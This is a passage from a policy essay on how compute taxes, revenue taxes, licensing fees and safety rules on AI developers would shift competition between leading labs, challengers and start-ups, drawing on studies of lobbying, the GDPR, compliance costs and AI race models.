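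None of these charges is likely to be the main obstacle to a new frontier lab. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. For a lab that spent at that rate for a year, a $50 million fee would add about 0.13% to those expenses. The fee would do more damage to smaller companies that adapt existing models, most of which aren't competing to build frontier models.

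### When a competitor is also the supplier

Many start-ups buy their AI from a company that also competes with them. Suppose a developer sells its own coding assistant for $100 a month. A start-up sells a similar product at the same price and pays the developer $60 of that for tokens.

With a 2% tax on revenue, the developer owes $2 on each sale of its own assistant. If the developer passes on the full tax when it sells tokens, the start-up pays about $1.20 more for the tokens it needs for each sale. The tax therefore gives the start-up a small advantage as long as it is below the threshold. Once it has grown past the threshold, it also owes $2 itself, so the tax costs it about $3.20 on each further sale. The developer still owes only $2, because it doesn't buy tokens from itself.

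In an example from the travel business, Tax Foundation (2026) calculates that such pyramiding turns a 3% digital services tax into a tax of about 39% on the combined income of several specialised companies. The figure is so high partly because the companies in the example have low profit margins. But at any margin, a tax on each sale favours a company that does everything itself, unless the law gives credit for tax paid earlier in the chain.

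Owning a data centre can bring a similar advantage. In the earlier example of Senator Wyden's tax, a company owed $36 million for using its own data centre. A cloud company that rented out an identical one for $1.5 billion would owe $45 million and would probably pass much of that on to its customers. A challenger that rents could therefore bear more tax for the same computing than an incumbent that owns its data centres.

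### Which charges the leaders might welcome

A company can gain from a charge that hurts its rivals more. In the three-company example, if the $50 million fee drives the challenger out of business and a quarter of the challenger's sales go to the incumbent, the incumbent gains $250 million in revenue. If 40% of that is profit, the incumbent earns an extra $100 million, which is $50 million more than it paid in the fee.

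*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models this incentive. In the model, large companies lobby for rules that raise fixed costs, such as the cost of a testing laboratory, because these rules push weaker rivals out. They don't lobby for rules that raise only the cost of each unit. The paper contrasts a tax on each packet of cigarettes, which companies of every size would resist, with the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Critics called that law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because Philip Morris supported it while smaller competitors fought it.

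The researchers then used machine learning to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company wanted stricter rules. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support them than one at the 25th percentile. The difference was larger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed. This is a correlation, so large companies may support rules for other reasons, but it remained after the researchers controlled for companies' research spending and social responsibility ratings.

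The same study found that companies with a lot of physical capital and debt tend to oppose stricter rules because they can't adapt easily. That may apply to developers that own expensive data centres. It is also unclear how much a company's size affects its political influence in general. Another analysis in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, found no sign that lobbying power is more concentrated where the economy is more concentrated, and pointed to the influence of small and medium-sized firms.

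We might therefore expect the leading labs to prefer licences and expensive paperwork to a tax on compute or tokens. Dario Amodei's suggestion of a 3% revenue tax doesn't fit this prediction, because Anthropic would be one of the largest payers. A company may accept a modest tax to win public goodwill or avoid a larger tax. Legislators should be more suspicious when a leading company supports a fixed requirement that adds little safety and its smaller rivals can't afford.

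### What a privacy law did to concentration

Most of the evidence from real markets is about rules rather than taxes or fees. The European Union began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites that year and recorded which outside companies supplied them with advertising, hosting and other technology. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated.

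The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, the index is 0.30. If all customers drop the smallest supplier, the index rises to about 0.36, an increase of almost a fifth. The increase after the GDPR was slightly smaller, and Google and Facebook gained the most.

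By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, but concentration in advertising had not. It rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. We can be more confident about the first week than about the later months, because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law and there was no good group of unaffected websites for comparison. The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement, since regulators issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020.

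Small suppliers lost business here because websites dropped them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites thought large suppliers offered better products or posed less legal risk. A tax on suppliers wouldn't create that legal risk for customers, since a bank doesn't break the law by buying from a developer that files its tax return late. But a safety law that made the bank liable for its supplier's mistakes could well lead the bank to choose the best-known developer.

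### Companies in the middle

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) examines compliance costs across the whole economy. It measures how much of each occupation's work involves following government rules, then uses data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of wages each company spent on that work. The average share was 1.34% by the paper's main measure.

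Medium-sized companies spent the largest share of wages on compliance. For firms with about 500 employees, that share was 47% larger than for the smallest firms and 18% larger than for the largest. If the smallest firms spent $1 out of every $100 in wages, those with 500 employees would spend $1.47 and the largest about $1.25. The researchers attribute the smallest firms' lower share to exemptions for small businesses and the largest firms' lower share to economies of scale, because a large company can give compliance work to a few specialists.

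An AI challenger may also be too big for the exemptions and too small to spread its costs. But the number of employees is a poor measure of size in this industry, where a few hundred people can spend billions on compute. The study also leaves out much of outside lawyers' work and the one-time cost of learning the rules, which matters most to new companies.

Other research finds a greater disadvantage for small firms. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses government documents to estimate the costs of rules introduced between 1970 and 2018. It finds that rising costs reduced the sales and profits of small companies and increased those of large ones. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Attack monopoly power with deregulation* (2023) cites Singla's estimate that regulation costs a typical small firm $9,093 per employee and a large one $5,246. The post also says that regulation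 can explain 31% to 37% of the increase in market power since 1970.

The two studies disagree about the smallest companies, probably in part because they measure different things. A government document may list a cost that many small companies never pay because they are exempt or ignore the rule. Trebbi and colleagues measured what companies spent on their own staff, which leaves out companies that closed because they couldn't comply.

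Their main results concern the work of complying with rules, not the tax a company owes. Faivre and Cen argue that a new tax may require less compliance work than a new safety rule. This advantage shrinks if the tax is based on something unfamiliar, such as a count of training operations that an auditor has to check.

### What theory says about digital taxes

Research on how digital taxes affect competition is largely theoretical, and the effect depends on how a platform makes its money. In *The Destination Service Tax, Multisided Platform Firms, and Local Firms*, Kind, Schindler and Schjelderup (2024) model a multinational that sells a product and also shows adverts to its buyers. It competes with a local company that only sells a product. The multinational keeps its price low because each extra buyer also brings in advertising revenue. If that revenue is $20 per buyer, a 10% tax on advertising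 cuts it to $18, so the multinational has less reason to keep its price low. When it raises its price, the local company can charge more too and earns a higher profit.

So the tax can help a smaller rival without helping customers. *Taxing One Side Hurts the Other*, a newer paper by the same researchers (Kind, Schindler and Schjelderup, 2025), similarly shows that a digital services tax may weaken price competition, leave consumers worse off and even reduce the country's tax revenue. The effect on prices isn't settled. According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the tax lowers prices when the link between sales and advertising is strong enough.

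*Tax incidence on competing two-sided platforms* (Belleflamme and Toulemonde, 2016) studies a tax that falls more heavily on one platform than on its competitor, as it would if only the leader were above a threshold. Normally the taxed platform raises its price and the competitor raises its own in response, which offsets part of the tax's cost to the taxed platform. But platforms such as Airbnb need both hosts and guests, and each group attracts the other. If that attraction is strong enough compared with the competition between platforms, the competitor's response can leave the taxed platform better off than before the tax. The competitor's new prices can also add to the taxed platform's loss.

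Language models have weaker network effects than these platforms, so a tax on the leader alone is more likely to have its usual effect of helping the challenger somewhat. A developer that earns money from adverts in a free chatbot would be more like these platforms.

Helping challengers isn't always good for society, even in ordinary markets. Cui suggests that a digital services tax might usefully reduce excessive entry, which happens when new companies mainly take customers from existing ones and duplicate their costs. The argument for fewer AI labs is similar but more serious, since the work they duplicate may be dangerous.

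### Exemptions and rising rates

The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt them. A $500 million threshold would spare the start-up in the example from all three charges and sacrifice almost no revenue. Fee waivers for small drug companies work similarly. If companies paid only on the amount above the threshold, they would have little reason to stay just below it.

Exempting the challenger is harder to justify. If the government taxed only compute spending above $1 billion, the challenger would owe nothing, yet $1 billion buys enough compute to train a very capable model. A rate that rises with spending would be a compromise. Suppose the first $500 million of compute is free of tax, the next $4.5 billion is taxed at 5%, and everything above that at 15%:

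- The incumbent owes $975 million, or 1.95% of its revenue.
- The challenger owes $25 million, or 2.5% of its revenue.
- The start-up owes nothing.

This raises $1 billion, about nine-tenths of what the flat 10% tax would collect, and cuts the challenger's tax bill by three-quarters. It also gives the incumbent a stronger reason to buy less compute, because each extra dollar of compute costs it 15 cents in tax instead of 10.

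However, tax rates that rise with compute spending also favour an industry with more labs. Ten labs that each spent $1 billion on compute would owe $250 million in total, while a single lab that spent $10 billion would owe $975 million. Taxing affiliated labs as one company wouldn't prevent this, because investors could back several independent labs.

### Taxing rents

A tax on rent, meaning profit above a normal return, would automatically spare most challengers. Suppose the incumbent has invested $60 billion and a normal return is 10%, or $6 billion a year. If it earns $15 billion, $9 billion of that is rent, and a 30% tax on the rent would raise $2.7 billion. The challenger makes a loss, so it would owe nothing.

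Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a cruder version, in which the corporate tax rate rises with a company's profit. If OpenAI earned $100 billion, it might pay 30% or more while an ordinary business paid 20%. The paper acknowledges that companies would try to avoid the tax by splitting up or reporting their profits elsewhere, and that the tax would need international cooperation, which has stalled. A large profit also isn't necessarily rent, because a company that earns $100 billion on a trillion dollars of investment may be getting only a normal return.

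Taxing profits would raise little from the leading AI developers while they are unprofitable. It might still affect their plans, since investors care about future profits. In Gan's race model, the labs speed up mainly to win a commercial prize, and a tax on the winner's rent would shrink that prize for all of them. But it would also leave each lab with less to lose in a catastrophe, and the risk of that loss is its main reason to be careful. The overall effect on the race is therefore uncertain.

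### Spending the money on public compute

A government could also use the revenue to buy compute for those who can't afford it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a small pilot programme in 2024 that gives researchers time on computers from public agencies and private companies. A compute tax that raised $1 billion a year would help universities a great deal, but it wouldn't create a serious rival to the leading companies, because $1 billion is only about a fortieth of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure.

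Who receives the compute matters more than how much is given. Giving it to weaker labs may help them catch up and make the race more dangerous, as a subsidy to the weaker lab can in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Giving it to outside safety researchers avoids that risk but does little for competition.

The government could instead help challengers pay for precautions. Suppose good protection against theft costs every lab $30 million a year. That is 0.06% of the incumbent's revenue and 3% of the challenger's. Covering half of that for ten smaller labs would cost the government $150 million a year. The smaller labs would be safer and under less pressure to skimp on security, although they would also have more money to compete.

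### Whether fewer labs would be safer

If racing is the main danger, entrenching incumbents may reduce the risk, and a charge that keeps challengers out could be safer than one that helps them enter. In Gan's model, more labs mean a faster race and a higher chance of catastrophe. A regulator can also supervise three companies more closely than thirty.

This argument assumes that the remaining labs would slow down. They may not if downloadable models are only three months behind. If a charge slowed the leaders by 10% for a year while the developers of downloadable models kept up their pace, those developers would gain more than a month. The followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders, but the leaders would still feel pressure to hurry. Keeping new companies out of one country would do even less if foreign labs kept racing.

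The race models also leave out what the winner might do with its power. A company with a large lead in AI could charge its customers heavily, influence governments and decide alone how to use systems that nobody else could match. Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated economic and political power. Competitors can also act as a check, for instance by exposing flaws in one another's models. Having only one company to supervise would no longer be an advantage if that company became powerful enough to resist its regulator.

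Studies of past taxes can't settle how a society should weigh these dangers, because that is partly a question of values. But the conflict doesn't arise for every company. A start-up that sells a tool for checking contracts adds almost nothing to the race, so there is no safety reason to charge it a flat fee. The difficult cases are the few challengers that could soon train models as dangerous as the leaders'.

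The government could tax challengers at a lower rate than incumbents but hold them to the same security and testing standards. New York's law uses the same revenue threshold for its fee and its safety plans, so companies below the threshold are exempt from both. Separate thresholds would close that gap by basing the fee on revenue and the required precautions on how capable a company's models are.

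A common limit on speed would also reduce the conflict, because an additional lab couldn't make the others go faster. Some conflict would remain, because each additional lab could still lose control of its model or let someone steal it.
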